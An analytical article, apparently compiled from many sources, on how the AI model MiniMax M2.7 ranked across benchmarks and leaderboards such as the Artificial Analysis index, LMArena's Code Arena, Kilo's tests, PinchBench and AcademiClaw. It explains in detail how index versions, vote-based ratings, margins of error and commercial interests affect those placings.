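- It may refer to PinchBench, a test of personal-assistant tasks on which AI-Radar reported that M2.7 came fifth with 86.2%. This matches the number exactly, but PinchBench has nothing to do with Artificial Analysis.
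- It may refer to one of Artificial Analysis's sub-indexes. M2.7 scored 62.1 on the Agentic Index and 41.9 on the Coding Index, and its strong office work would make fifth place on the Agentic Index plausible.

GDPval-AA seems the best fit for the fifth-place account because of the Opus variants, but its 18 March ranking placed M2.7 sixth, so it does not confirm the account either. Until someone produces the table, it is only safe to say that M2.7 was eighth on the main index and that the fifth place comes from an unidentified ranking.

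A full top ten for the main index is difficult to reconstruct because Artificial Analysis has since moved its site to newer versions. The scores it published on 25 March put M2.7 and GLM-5 at 50, MiMo-V2-Pro at 49 and Kimi K2.5 at 47. A few tenths of a point decided whether M2.7 or GLM-5 came first, and MiMo-V2-Pro was only one point behind, so very little separated eighth place from ninth or tenth.

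### The highest rating among open-source models

MiniMax called M2.7's GDPval-AA rating "the highest among open-source models", but M2.7 was not open source on 18 March because its weights were closed. A week later, Artificial Analysis noted that MiniMax had not announced whether it would release them.

Several reports repeated the claim anyway. VentureBeat relayed the claim that M2.7 had the highest rating among "open-source-accessible" models, in an article that called M2.7 proprietary. The Decoder attributed a claim about "open-weight models" to MiniMax.

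GLM-5, whose weights were available, was rated 1408 in the same table. It had a better claim to the title that day than M2.7, and it was well ahead of MiniMax's best open model, M2.5, which was rated 1202.

MiniMax may already have been planning to release M2.7's weights, as it did on 11 April. M2.7 would then have been the highest-rated open-weight model if no rival had overtaken it in the meantime, but confirming that would have required a new comparison. Calling it "open-source" was still wrong after the release, because open-source licences allow commercial use and M2.7's restricted it.

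### M3's score of 55

MiniMax M3 scored 55 on the index, according to an Artificial Analysis article of 8 June 2026. M2.7 scored 5 points lower on the same version of the index, so the two scores can be compared directly. The models used about the same number of output tokens, 91 million for M3 and 87 million for M2.7.

M3 gained 9 points on HLE, 7 on IFBench, 6 on GPQA Diamond and 5 on AA-LCR, but lost 2 on SciCode. Its GDPval-AA rating was about 1670, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and behind Claude Opus 4.8, which was rated 1890.

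M3 declined even more factual questions than M2.7 had, attempting only 30.9%, fewer than any comparable model. Its hallucination rate fell to 16.1%. But it answered only 15.0% of the questions correctly, down from M2.7's 26%, and about 14% incorrectly, so its correct answers again barely outnumbered its wrong ones. M2.7's caution had not reduced its number of correct answers, but M3 probably declined many questions that it could have answered.

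GDPval-AA ratings had drifted a little by then. Sonnet 4.6's rating rose from 1633 in March to 1676 in June, although neither the model nor the index version had changed. New opponents and comparisons can move a rating this way. M3's lead over M2.7's March rating was about 176 points, and perhaps 40 of those points could be drift.

### How the index changed

Eight days after the article on M3, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1 of the index, and M3's score fell from 55 to 44 even though the model had not changed. Artificial Analysis had replaced τ²-Bench and Terminal-Bench Hard with harder tests, dropped IFBench because the leading models all did too well on it, and given more weight to agentic tasks.

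It also changed GDPval-AA. The new version allowed 250 turns instead of 100, used three judges, and set human expert performance at 1000. GPT-5.5's rating fell from 1769 to 1531. M2.7's rating of 1494 comes from the old scale, so comparing it with the new ratings would make M2.7 look almost as good as GPT-5.5, a much stronger model.

The index has changed several more times since:

| Version | In use from | Main changes |
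|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | Added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | Harder agentic tests, new GDPval-AA scale, no IFBench |
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | New grading models |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | Added long office projects and questions about PDFs, removed GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Harder command-line test, added office automation |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | Removed GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR and HLE, added new coding and science tests |
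| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | More reliable grading of CritPt |

By December, Artificial Analysis had moved its index to version 5.0.2, which uses none of the ten tests behind M2.7's score of 50 in their original form. It includes a newer version of AA-Omniscience and harder versions of HLE, CritPt and the command-line test.

Scores usually fall with a new version of the index because Artificial Analysis replaces tests that have become too easy. VentureBeat reported in January that the top models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version. M2.7's score of 50 would therefore have put it near the top of the index in January, but by 18 March companies had released several stronger models and it ranked eighth.

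Scores of the same models on different versions show how much the scale has moved:

| Model | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1.1 | 4.3 | 5.0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 55 | 44 | – | – | 19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | – | – | – |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 60 | – | 50 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 63 | 51 | – |

The scores for Opus 5 come from two announcements, by Artificial Analysis (2026) in August and by Artificial Analysis in September.

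Subtracting a fixed number of points doesn't convert a score from one version of the index to another. M3 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost similar amounts in the change to version 4.1, 11 and 12 points, but M3 lost another 25 by December because it is very weak at some of the newer tests. It scored 2% on the latest command-line benchmark and less than 1% on a science benchmark that also uses the command line. Together, these two benchmarks made up a quarter of the index when version 5.0 came out. Stronger models can lose far less, and two models with the same score on one version may be far apart on the next.

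### M4's score of 47

MiniMax M4 came out in December 2026 and scored 47 on the index. M2.7 scored 3 points more in March, but M4 is a much better model. M3 scores only 19 on the version of the index used for M4, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). M2.7 was weaker than M3 on most tests, so it would probably score no higher than 19 on that version.

M4 improved most over M3 on long command-line tasks, where its score rose from 2% to 56%, and on the related science benchmark, where it scored 43%. It was level with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the overall index and cost less than half as much per task, at $1.74 compared with $3.68. These are average costs per task, a measure Artificial Analysis introduced in June, and aren't comparable with the $176 for M2.7's complete run.

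Artificial Analysis ranked M4 41st of the 99 models in its price group, whereas M2.7's eighth place was among all models. Artificial Analysis compares a proprietary model only with others in its price range. M4 was in the most expensive of three groups, for models with a blended price above $1 per million tokens, and the median score in that group was 43. With three parts input to one part output, M4 costs about $1.38 and M2.7 about $0.53, so M2.7 would have been in the middle group.

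M4's weights were not available when Artificial Analysis tested it. As with M2.7, MiniMax presented M4 as a leading open model, while Artificial Analysis listed it as proprietary.

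## Eighth place in LMArena's coding category

On 20 March 2026, two days after its release, M2.7 ranked eighth on Code Arena, LMArena's leaderboard for building websites and apps. Its rating was 1452, four points below Gemini 3.1 Pro and six above GLM-5, which is too close to show which of the three was better. Code Arena is a different ranking from the one LMArena calls its "coding category". M2.7 also ranked eighth on the Artificial Analysis index, which is separate from both.

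### How votes become ratings

LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in early 2026, ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers to the same request.

Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that the site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which it can fit to all the results at once. The order of the votes therefore doesn't affect the ratings, whereas a chess player's Elo rating changes after each game. The ratings can otherwise be read like Elo ratings.

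For example, if users prefer model A to B in 60 of 100 votes, and B to C in 60 of 100, A's odds of beating B are 1.5 to 1, and so are B's odds of beating C. Multiplying the two gives A's odds of beating C, which are 2.25 to 1, or about 69 wins in 100. If A wins only 60 of its 100 votes against C, no three ratings can match all the results, and the calculation produces the ratings that fit best overall.

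The error margin depends mainly on the number of votes. For a model that meets evenly matched opponents, the 95% margin is roughly:

margin in rating points = 681 / √(number of votes)

The formula gives about 17 points for 1,643 votes and 7 points for 8,867. Arena (2026) listed margins of 16 and 8 points for models with those vote counts in its Code Arena table of 12 February, so the formula is close enough to use where a margin is missing.

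LMArena also filters out votes where an answer revealed the model's identity, and votes from users with statistically odd voting patterns, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Other biases need to be corrected in the ratings. When the site began inserting anonymous comparisons into ordinary chats, it found that users favoured the model on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

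### Two coding leaderboards

The coding category is part of LMArena's text leaderboard. It uses votes in which users compare two written answers to a programming request. In October 2025 the site removed requests that only looked like code.

In Code Arena, models build websites or apps by creating and editing files and executing code over several steps, and users compare the finished results. When Code Arena launched in November 2025, TestingCatalog reported that people judge how well the result works, how easy it is to use and how closely it follows the request. Since February 2026, the site has split the leaderboard into single-page HTML work and larger applications built with React, a popular web framework.

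The two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's page is titled after the text category but describes a site where users vote on websites.

A model can rank high on Code Arena but not in the text coding category, or the reverse. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings, shows Claude Opus 5 first on Code Arena in August but outside the top ten in the text coding category. Claude Opus 4.6 was third in the text category but outside the top ten on Code Arena. Differences in rank also mean less in the text category, where only 36 points separated first place from thirtieth.

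M2.7 joined both leaderboards on 18 March, so the date alone doesn't show which one ranked it eighth. The evidence for Code Arena is a copy of the table in *Best AI Tools for Developers (According to Arena.ai)* (2026), an article by the online course provider FreeAcademy. M2.7's place in the text coding category that month is unknown. It was not in the top ten of the general text leaderboard in the same article, and IT之家's August list of Chinese models in the text coding category's top 30 includes no MiniMax model.

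### The table of 20 March

The last column is calculated from the ratings.

| Place | Entry | Rating | M2.7's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1547 | 37% |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 1547 | 37% |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1521 | 40% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking) | 1490 | 45% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1467 | 48% |
| 6 | GPT-5.4 (high) | 1458 | 49% |
| 7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1456 | 49% |
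| 8 | MiniMax M2.7 | 1452 | – |
| 9 | GLM-5 | 1446 | 51% |
| 10 | GLM-4.7 | 1440 | 52% |

The table lists model variants separately, so Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 each take two places. M2.7 would be sixth if each model counted once, and MiniMax would be fourth among companies, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The GPT-5.4 entry was probably running in Codex, because those were the versions that Arena had added to Code Arena on 12 March.

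FreeAcademy copied the ratings without the margins of error or vote counts. Every model in Arena's February table had at least 968 votes, so M2.7 probably had about a thousand or more. Its margin of error would then be at most 22 points, or about 16 if it had 1,600 votes, as several recently added models did in February.

With a margin of 16 points, M2.7's true rating could plausibly be anywhere from 1436 to 1468. LMArena publishes a "rank spread" for each model, which runs from the best to the worst place that the margins allow. M2.7's would have run from fifth to at least tenth. Users clearly preferred the top four entries to M2.7, but its order relative to the other five was largely due to chance. Reliably separating it from GLM-5, six points away, would have required about 26,000 votes for each model, and no model had more than 16,009 in February.

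Many of M2.7's votes were probably cast before its release. Code Arena averaged about 1,800 votes a day that spring, so M2.7 would have needed to appear in more than half of the comparisons on 18 March to get a thousand votes that day. LMArena lets companies test unreleased models anonymously, then marks their scores as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. FreeAcademy's copy has no such mark, but it may have left it out.

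Mordi, writing for the news site AIGazine, reported a ranking by company that partly confirms the table. Xiaomi was sixth with 1436 points, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Z.ai and MiniMax, which fits FreeAcademy's ratings. But if Mordi named the companies in order of rank, Z.ai had already overtaken MiniMax.

GPT-5.2 (high) is missing from FreeAcademy's top ten for 20 March, although DualMedia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a web agency's article, lists it fifth at 1471 earlier in the month. The other models lost only 4 to 13 points between the two tables, so its score is unlikely to have dropped below 1440. LMArena had probably withdrawn the model, since its vote count had already stopped rising by February. If FreeAcademy left it out by mistake, M2.7 was ninth.

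The table also provides a rough check on MiniMax's announced 88% win rate for M2.7 over M2.5. M2.5 was outside the top ten, so its rating was at most 1440. It was probably at least as good as M2.1 Preview, an older MiniMax model rated 1407 in February. Those two limits give M2.7 an expected win rate over M2.5 of about 52 to 56%. An 88% win rate would require M2.5 to have a rating of about 1106, near the bottom of the leaderboard. People who compared web pages therefore saw a much smaller improvement than MiniMax's figure implies.

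### MiniMax's other placings on Code Arena

M2.1 Preview and M3 both started near the top and then lost points.

| Model | Date | Place | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.1 Preview | Late December 2025 | 6 | 1445 | – |
| M2.1 Preview | 9 January 2026 | 7 | 1432 ±9 | 5,259 |
| M2.1 Preview | 12 January 2026 | 7 | 1427 ±9 | 5,817 |
| M2.1 Preview | 12 February 2026 | 12 | 1407 ±8 | 8,867 |
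| M2.7 | 20 March 2026 | 8 | 1452 | – |
| M3 | Early June 2026 | 7 | 1531 | – |
| M3 | 5 June 2026 | – | 1528 | – |
| M3 | 19 June 2026 | – | 1505 | – |

Ullah, also at AIGazine, reported M2.1 Preview's sixth place. The ratings Ullah gives for the five models above it match those in LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) of 29 December, the day the site added M2.1 Preview. The sixth model in that table had 1441 points, so M2.1 Preview's 1445 would have put it in sixth place.

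The January rows come from two editions of LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026), the later dated 12 January. The surviving copies give company names without model names, but M2.1 Preview is the only MiniMax model that fits.

LMArena announced on X that M3 had placed seventh with 1531 points, about level with GLM-5.1; traeai's *MiniMax M3 has landed in the Arena* reproduces the post. M3's score was 1528 on 5 June (Arena, 2026) and had fallen to 1505 by 19 June (Arena, 2026).

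These falls were mostly specific to the MiniMax models. M2.1 Preview began four points ahead of GLM-4.7 and was 35 points behind it by February, while GLM-4.7's rating barely changed. M3 lost 23 points in two weeks in June, while the ratings of three other models on the same pages changed by between −7 and +5 points.

M2.7's rating may have fallen in the same way. Two earlier or later models are only weak evidence of a pattern, but a fall like M3's would have taken M2.7 to about 1429, below every rating in March's top ten.

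### Why the rank stayed level while the rating rose

M3's first rating was 86 points higher than M2.1 Preview's, but it ranked one place lower because several very strong models had been added since. Code Arena grew from 33 models to 85 between December and June.

M3 ranked lower than M2.1 Preview had, but its score was at first closer to the leader's. M2.1 Preview began 67 points behind the leader, so it would be expected to win about 40% of comparisons between the two. M2.7 was 95 points behind, for an expected 37%. On 5 June, M3 was 39 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 4.7, for an expected 44%. Claude Fable 5 then joined the leaderboard, and two weeks later M3 was 149 points behind the leader.

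The original M2 fell from 21st to 27th between 9 January and 12 February, although its rating dropped by only two points.

M2.7's gain over M2.1 Preview depends on which ratings are compared. Their first ratings are only seven points apart, but M2.1 Preview had dropped to 1407 by February, 45 points below M2.7's March rating. The 45-point gap is probably a better measure of the improvement, although M2.7's rating may not have settled either.

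The whole group from March is now far down the list. In the HTML ranking that Arena (2026) published on 4 December, GPT-5.4 in Codex is 89th of 165 entries, GLM-5 is 97th and M2.5 is 112th. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, has 1,854 points and should beat M2.7 about 91% of the time if M2.7 is still near 1,450.

### Private tests and unequal data

The best-known criticism of LMArena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues. They studied the site's original chatbot leaderboard, before Code Arena existed, and found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. The site also showed closed models to users more often than open ones and removed fewer closed models.

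Choosing the best of several private scores inflates a rating even when all the versions are equally good. With a margin of error of 16 points, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions would be rated about 13 points too high on average. On 20 March, 12 points separated eighth place from tenth.

New votes after the release should gradually correct this, which is why LMArena uses the "preliminary" mark, introduced in September 2025, some months after the paper. The falls of M2.1 Preview and M3 would be expected if MiniMax had picked versions that scored well by luck, but a single version can also get lucky in its early votes. MiniMax hasn't said how many versions of M2.7 it tested.

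The other complaint is that companies whose models appear more often get more data on what users ask and which answers they prefer. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs. To test how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained models on different proportions of it. A moderate amount raised scores on ArenaHard, an automated test built from LMArena requests, by an estimated 112%, but helped little on other tasks.

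LMArena rejected the charge of unfairness. It said that every company could submit models for testing, and that one company's decision to submit more did not put the others at a disadvantage. It also said that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because nobody else could test them, and objected that the 112% came from a test graded by a language model, with no human votes.

The last point is fair, since ArenaHard can't show how many places a company would gain on the real leaderboard. The first is weaker, because testing more versions gives a lab a statistical advantage even if every lab is allowed to do it. A small lab may not be able to afford ten versions of a model.

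MiniMax does not seem to have lacked data from Code Arena. In LMArena's table of 9 January, MiniMax's two models received about 8% of the votes listed by model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which together had half of the 34 models, received about 60%. These counts exclude any private tests.

### What votes and hidden tests each miss

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how well answers persuade typical users, not how models perform in long tasks with real consequences. That is a reasonable worry about the text leaderboard, where a confident explanation can win a vote without anyone running the code. It applies less to Code Arena because, as Epoch AI notes, users there see applications even when they contain errors, so a page that fails to load will probably lose.

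Users can also judge things that hidden tests rarely check, such as whether a page looks good, the menus make sense and the result is what they had in mind. Because their requests are new, memorized solutions are less of a problem than on SWE-bench Pro.

But a user who tries a page for only a minute will miss many problems. A booking page may look excellent but let two people reserve the same room or expose every customer's address. The user may never notice that the code is hard to maintain. Most Code Arena requests are also for new software, so the votes provide little evidence of how well a model changes existing software, which SWE-bench Pro tests.

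These differences may help explain why M2.7 looks closer to Opus 4.6 in MiniMax's tests than on Code Arena. The two models tied on VIBE-Pro, where Claude Code judges the finished applications. On Code Arena, users can be expected to prefer Opus about 63% of the time. The tasks differ, since VIBE-Pro includes phone apps and simulations. But MiniMax trained M2.7 with a judge much like VIBE-Pro's, and Code Arena's users had no stake in the model. Their preference for Opus is better evidence for someone choosing a model to build websites.

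Gemini 3.1 Pro was far behind M2.7 on VIBE-Pro but level with it on Code Arena. Either Claude Code judged Gemini's applications more harshly than people would have, or Gemini is better at web pages than at the other kinds of application in MiniMax's test.

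## Tests by developers and coding-tool companies

Coding-tool companies, university researchers and individual developers also tested M2.7, usually on fewer than 150 tasks. It came close to Claude Opus 4.6 on routine programming and assistant work. But it finished last of six models on a set of hard tasks from university students, and it did worse than M2.5 on two other tests. Some testers have a commercial interest in the results because they sell access to the models or sell services to the companies that make them.

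### Kilo's comparison with Opus 4.6

Kilo makes a free coding assistant, Kilo Code, and sells access to more than 500 models through it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that M2.7 scored only 1.1 points below Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. In *We Tested MiniMax M2.7 Against Claude Opus 4.6*, Kilo checked whether the two models were as close in practice. It prepared three TypeScript tasks and gave both models the same prompts in Kilo Code.

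The first task was to build a system that receives, processes and stores events, following a specification with seven components. Both models built all seven. Opus split the code into modules and wrote 41 tests that send real requests to the system. M2.7 used fewer files and wrote 20 tests that check individual functions, so they would miss faults in how the parts connect. Opus left out the README, an instruction file the specification asked for.

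For the second task, Kilo planted six bugs in an order-processing system and gave the models a log file, a record of memory use and a list of the six symptoms. Both models found all six causes. Both fixed a bug that let two orders claim the same stock, but only Opus added code to release the reserved items if the rest of an order fails. M2.7 fixed a rounding bug better, because it calculated in whole cents while Opus rounded the total afterwards.

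The third task was a security audit of software with ten planted flaws. Both models found all ten, but M2.7's repairs were weaker. To protect stored passwords, Opus used scrypt, a deliberately slow function, with different random data for each password. M2.7 used a fast function and the same secret for every password, so a thief who obtained both the database and the secret could test guesses quickly. M2.7's output included a note that a slower method would be better. M2.7 also disabled a feature that Opus made safe, and it limited repeated requests only at login, while Opus also limited them for registration and password resets.

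The three tasks cost $3.67 with Opus and $0.27 with M2.7. The $3.40 saved pays for about three and a half minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. A team that reviews every change could spend more than that repairing a single weak fix. The saving matters more for a company that runs thousands of jobs with little review.

### How Kilo arrived at "90% of the quality"

Kilo summed up the comparison as "90% of the quality for 7% of the cost". The 7% is $0.27 divided by $3.67. The 90% comes from Kilo's own scoring, which gave up to 35 points for the first task, 30 for the second and 35 for the third. Kilo scored the work after both models had finished, but it does not say whether the scorers knew which model had done which work.

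The 90% is most likely M2.7's total divided by Opus's. Opus lost two points for the missing README, so its total was at most 98, and 90% of that is 88. The gap would then be about ten points, four of which came from the security audit. CodingFleet, which also offers M2.7 to its customers, gives the totals as 86 and 91. Those totals are doubtful, because 86 is about 95% of 91, and a five-point gap with four points from the security audit leaves only one for M2.7's simpler code structure, weaker tests and missing stock release.

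The percentage also depends on how the points were divided between finding flaws and fixing them. Suppose two models find every flaw, but one model's fixes earn 80% as many points as the other's. The weaker model gets 90% of the stronger one's score if finding the flaws earns half the available points, and 84% if it earns a fifth.

M2.7 and Opus both found all 16 faults in Kilo's test, and Kilo concluded that M2.7 had matched Opus at detecting problems. The test was too easy to establish that. A model that finds only 83% of such faults would still find all 16 about 5% of the time. Opus could therefore be noticeably better at finding harder bugs.

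Kilo's *MiniMax M2.7 is here*, a sales page, advertises "near-Opus performance at a fraction of the cost". Kilo says it charges the same token prices as the models' makers, and it also offers Opus, so it has no obvious reason to favour M2.7. But it benefits if customers conclude they need different models for different jobs, because its product makes switching between them easy.

### PinchBench

Kilo also runs PinchBench, which tests models in OpenClaw, a popular open-source scaffold for AI assistants. The tasks include scheduling meetings, sorting email, managing files and writing code. In the first version, a script checked each of the 23 tasks and then Claude Opus scored the work, according to BestHub's *PinchBench*. Kilo sells a hosted version of OpenClaw for $9 a month, as a Chinese-language guide, also titled *PinchBench*, points out.

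Kilo reported in *MiniMax-M2.7 Is Now Available in Kilo* (2026) that M2.7 scored 86.2% on 18 March and placed fifth of 50 models. Opus 4.6 scored 87.4%, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 both scored 86.4%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-plus scored 85.8%. Kilo's sales page ranks M2.7 fifth in its headline but fourth in its list of these five models, so the list probably omits one entry. Kilo's ranking may be the source of the disputed fifth place attributed to the Artificial Analysis index.

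Fewer than two points separated first place from ninth. The test had 23 tasks, so the 1.2-point gap between Opus and M2.7 equals about a quarter of one task. M2.7's 3.7-point gain over M2.5, which scored 82.5%, also equals less than one task.

The first version also had serious faults, which Kilo described in *PinchBench 2.0 is here*. The leaderboard averaged only the tasks a model had completed, so a model that ran one easy task could outrank one that ran all 23. At least one task was nearly impossible. Grading sometimes began before the record of a model's work was complete, which led to wrong scores. Kilo does not say which models this affected.

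Version 2 has 148 tasks and uses Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, as its default judge. By November 2026, Kilo's page for M2.7 listed a score of 71.7%, which ranked 40th among 50 official models. That score is not comparable with the 86.2% from March, because the tasks and the judge are different. Some of the new tasks involve identifying images, which M2.7 cannot read. Older models have also dropped in rank as newer ones were added. M2.5 fell from 42nd to 44th between two copies of its page, although its score stayed at 68.0%.

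In Kilo's PinchBench figures, M2.7 scored 3.7 points higher than M2.5, both in March and on version 2. Reports that M2.5 scored slightly higher may come from individual runs, since users can submit their own results and a good run of M2.5 could beat a poor run of M2.7.

M2.7 led on version 2, but it was much slower and more expensive than M2.5 if Kilo's figures are right. Kilo lists an average time of 166 minutes and an average cost of $1.54 per benchmark run for M2.7, compared with 21 minutes and $0.15 for M2.5. But $0.15 for 148 tasks is about a tenth of a cent each, which is very little for agentic work, so some of M2.5's runs may have covered fewer tasks.

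### Kilo Bench

M2.7 came second of five models in Kilo Bench, a harder test of programming and command-line work, passing 42 of the 89 tasks (47%). Each model received one prompt per task and worked alone for up to an hour, depending on the task. Qwen3.5-plus came first with 44 tasks (49%). The other three models were GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and another Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-397B. Kilo did not include Opus, GPT-5.4 or Gemini, so these results can't be used to compare M2.7 with them.

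Kilo found that M2.7 read widely before it wrote anything, opening related files and tracing how different parts of the code used one another. This helped on some tasks, but on others M2.7 may have run out of time. It used about 2.8 million input tokens per attempt, which would cost 84 cents at full price and less with discounts for repeated input. Its median task took 355 seconds, notably longer than with earlier MiniMax models.

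MiniMax reported that M2.7 scored 57.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line test, which is higher than its score on Kilo Bench. Both tests have 89 tasks, and several of the tasks Kilo mentions resemble tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the two may be largely the same test. MiniMax used a different scaffold and allowed two hours per task, and the time limit may partly explain the higher score.

M2.7 was the only model to solve a task in SPARQL, a language for searching databases. It correctly used a condition about EU countries to decide which entries qualified, without removing other countries from the results. Each of the five models solved at least one task that the other four failed. Together they solved 60 of the 89 tasks, 36% more than the best single model, and Kilo concluded that the models were "complementary".

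Chance could produce much of that effect. In a separate OpenClaw test by the developer suyoumo, M2.7 passed 35.7% of tasks on a single attempt but 50.0% at least once in three attempts, a 40% relative improvement from running the same model again. It passed only 20.2% of tasks all three times. Kilo would need to repeat its test to find out how many of the unique successes reflected real differences between the models.

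A user who commented on Kilo's article reported a much worse experience. M2.7 ignored the steps of a software migration plan, created dummy components and left parts of the work undone. The user considered it noticeably worse than M2.5. This is one person's account, but a short test with a clear prompt could miss this kind of failure.

### BridgeBench and Design Arena

VentureBeat reported that M2.7 placed 19th on BridgeBench, a test by the coding startup BridgeMind, and that M2.5 placed 12th. The test is meant for "vibe coding", in which a user describes software in ordinary language and the model writes it. According to AIGazine, it had 130 tasks in February, covering debugging, algorithms, security, restructuring code, writing new code and user interfaces.

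The two models' ranks do not show how much worse M2.7 did than M2.5. The blog WhyOps noted that M2.5 scored 59.7 in February, just behind Opus 4.6 at 60.1. If many models had similar scores, a small drop could have put M2.7 seven places below M2.5.

Slow or unreliable service can also lower a model's result. GLM-5 scored 41.5 in February after completing about 75 of the 130 tasks, with an average response time of 157 seconds. M2.7 was new in March and ran only on MiniMax's service, so it may have had similar trouble, but there is no direct evidence of this. The leaderboard publicizes BridgeMind's coding business.

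Mordi reported that M2.7 placed 12th on Design Arena, with a rating just below 1300. Users of the site choose a category, such as websites, games or 3D design, and enter a request. Four anonymous models respond, users vote on pairs of results, and the site converts the votes into ratings much as LMArena does, according to Huge Magazine (2026).

M2.7 gained more than 25 Elo points over M2.5 in game development and more than 15 in 3D design. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons, and a 15-point lead about 52%. These improvements are modest, and the win rates they imply are far below the 88% that MiniMax announced.

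Arcada Labs runs Design Arena, according to Y Combinator's *Design Arena*. Sacra's *Design Arena private evaluation services* reports that the company earns most of its money by selling private evaluations and data on users' preferences to AI developers. Some of the companies it ranks may therefore also be its customers, though it is unknown whether MiniMax is one of them.

### AcademiClaw

The most detailed academic test of M2.7 is in *AcademiClaw* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Undergraduates submitted 230 problems from their coursework, research, competitions and personal projects. They had to have tried each problem with at least one AI agent that failed or needed a lot of help. Experts then selected 80 tasks, 49 in English and 31 in Chinese, ranging from mathematical proofs to training a model on a graphics processor.

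Six models attempted each task once in OpenClaw. The scoring combined methods such as running the code, checking file formats and having GPT-5.2 judge written work. In a trial on 25 pieces of work, GPT-5.2's scores correlated closely with those of human experts (0.91). A model passed a task if it scored at least 75 out of 100. The number of tasks passed is calculated from the pass rates.

| Model | Average score | Pass rate | Tasks passed |
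|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.9 | 55.0% | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.3 | 55.0% | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.6 | 42.5% | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.7 | 40.0% | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.3 | 43.8% | 35 |
| M2.7 | 63.1 | 37.5% | 30 |

M2.7 came last on both measures, but only two tasks behind Qwen3.5-397B and four behind GPT-5.4. Gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

Its 14-task deficit to Opus is more reliable. All six models failed 23 of the tasks, so at least one model passed each of the other 57. Opus passed 44 of these, which means that M2.7 can have passed at most 13 that Opus failed. In that case Opus would have passed 27 that M2.7 failed, and the two would have had different results on 40 tasks. The 95% margin on the gap is then:

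1.96 × √40 = 12.4 tasks

Opus's lead is larger than that, and the margin would be smaller if the models had differed on fewer tasks.

M2.7 often partly completed tasks, but not well enough to pass. When Lu and colleagues raised the passing score from 75 to 80, M2.7's pass rate fell to 23.8% and Opus's to 46.2%. That fits Kilo's finding that M2.7 identified the same problems as Opus but fixed them less thoroughly.

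Results varied by subject. M2.7 averaged 69.7 on machine-learning tasks, above GPT-5.4's 60.4 and close to Opus's 72.6. It was weakest relative to the others on language and creative work, where it scored 64.4 and GPT-5.4 scored 83.7. On one task, extracting a family tree from the novel *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, M2.7 scored 3 while the American models scored between 86 and 92. That task accounts for about one point of the 8.8-point gap between M2.7's average and Opus's.

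The university researchers have no obvious commercial stake in the ranking, but their choice of tasks may have affected it. Students submitted problems that existing agents had handled badly, which would put any model they used often at a disadvantage. If they mainly used American models, M2.7 may be further behind on ordinary academic work than the results suggest. The students also all studied computer science at one university.

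### Other tests of M2.7

M2.7 did worse than M2.5 on Auto-ClawEval Mini, a set of 104 simulated environments for AI agents. Wizwand's *Agent Evaluation on Auto-ClawEval Mini (104 environments)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists an overall score of 44.9 for M2.7 in April 2026 and 51.4 for M2.5. M2.7 had a lower completion rate than M2.5, 35.7% to 45.0%, but a higher safety score, 94.2 to 92.3.

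Appwrite, which makes software for running the server side of apps, tested models with 191 questions about its own product. M2.7 answered 180 correctly and ranked eighth of 12. The test is useful to Appwrite's customers and promotes the company, but it is too narrow to show much about M2.7's general ability.

### Why the placings differ

The tests differ in the tasks they set, the software around the model and who or what judged the work. A dash means the tester's method is unclear.

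| Test | Tasks | Scaffold | Judge | M2.7's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilo's comparison | 3 | Kilo Code | Kilo | 2nd of 2 |
| PinchBench, March | 23 | OpenClaw | Scripts and Claude Opus | 5th of 50 |
| Kilo Bench | 89 | Kilo's command-line tool | – | 2nd of 5 |
| BridgeBench | 130 | – | – | 19th |
| Design Arena | Users' requests | – | Users | 12th |
| AcademiClaw | 80 | OpenClaw | Several methods, including GPT-5.2 | 6th of 6 |

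M2.7 scored 1.2 points below Opus 4.6 on PinchBench and 8.8 points below it on AcademiClaw. Both benchmarks ran the two models in OpenClaw, so a different scaffold can't easily explain why the gaps differ. The difficulty of the tasks probably matters most. Many strong models can sort email or create files, so their scores on such tasks end up close together, while harder tasks leave more room for differences.

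The choice of judge can also affect the rankings. Opus 4.6 came first on PinchBench with a Claude Opus model as judge, and a slight preference for familiar work could explain its 1.2-point lead. Design Arena's users, like Code Arena's, mainly judge what they can see.

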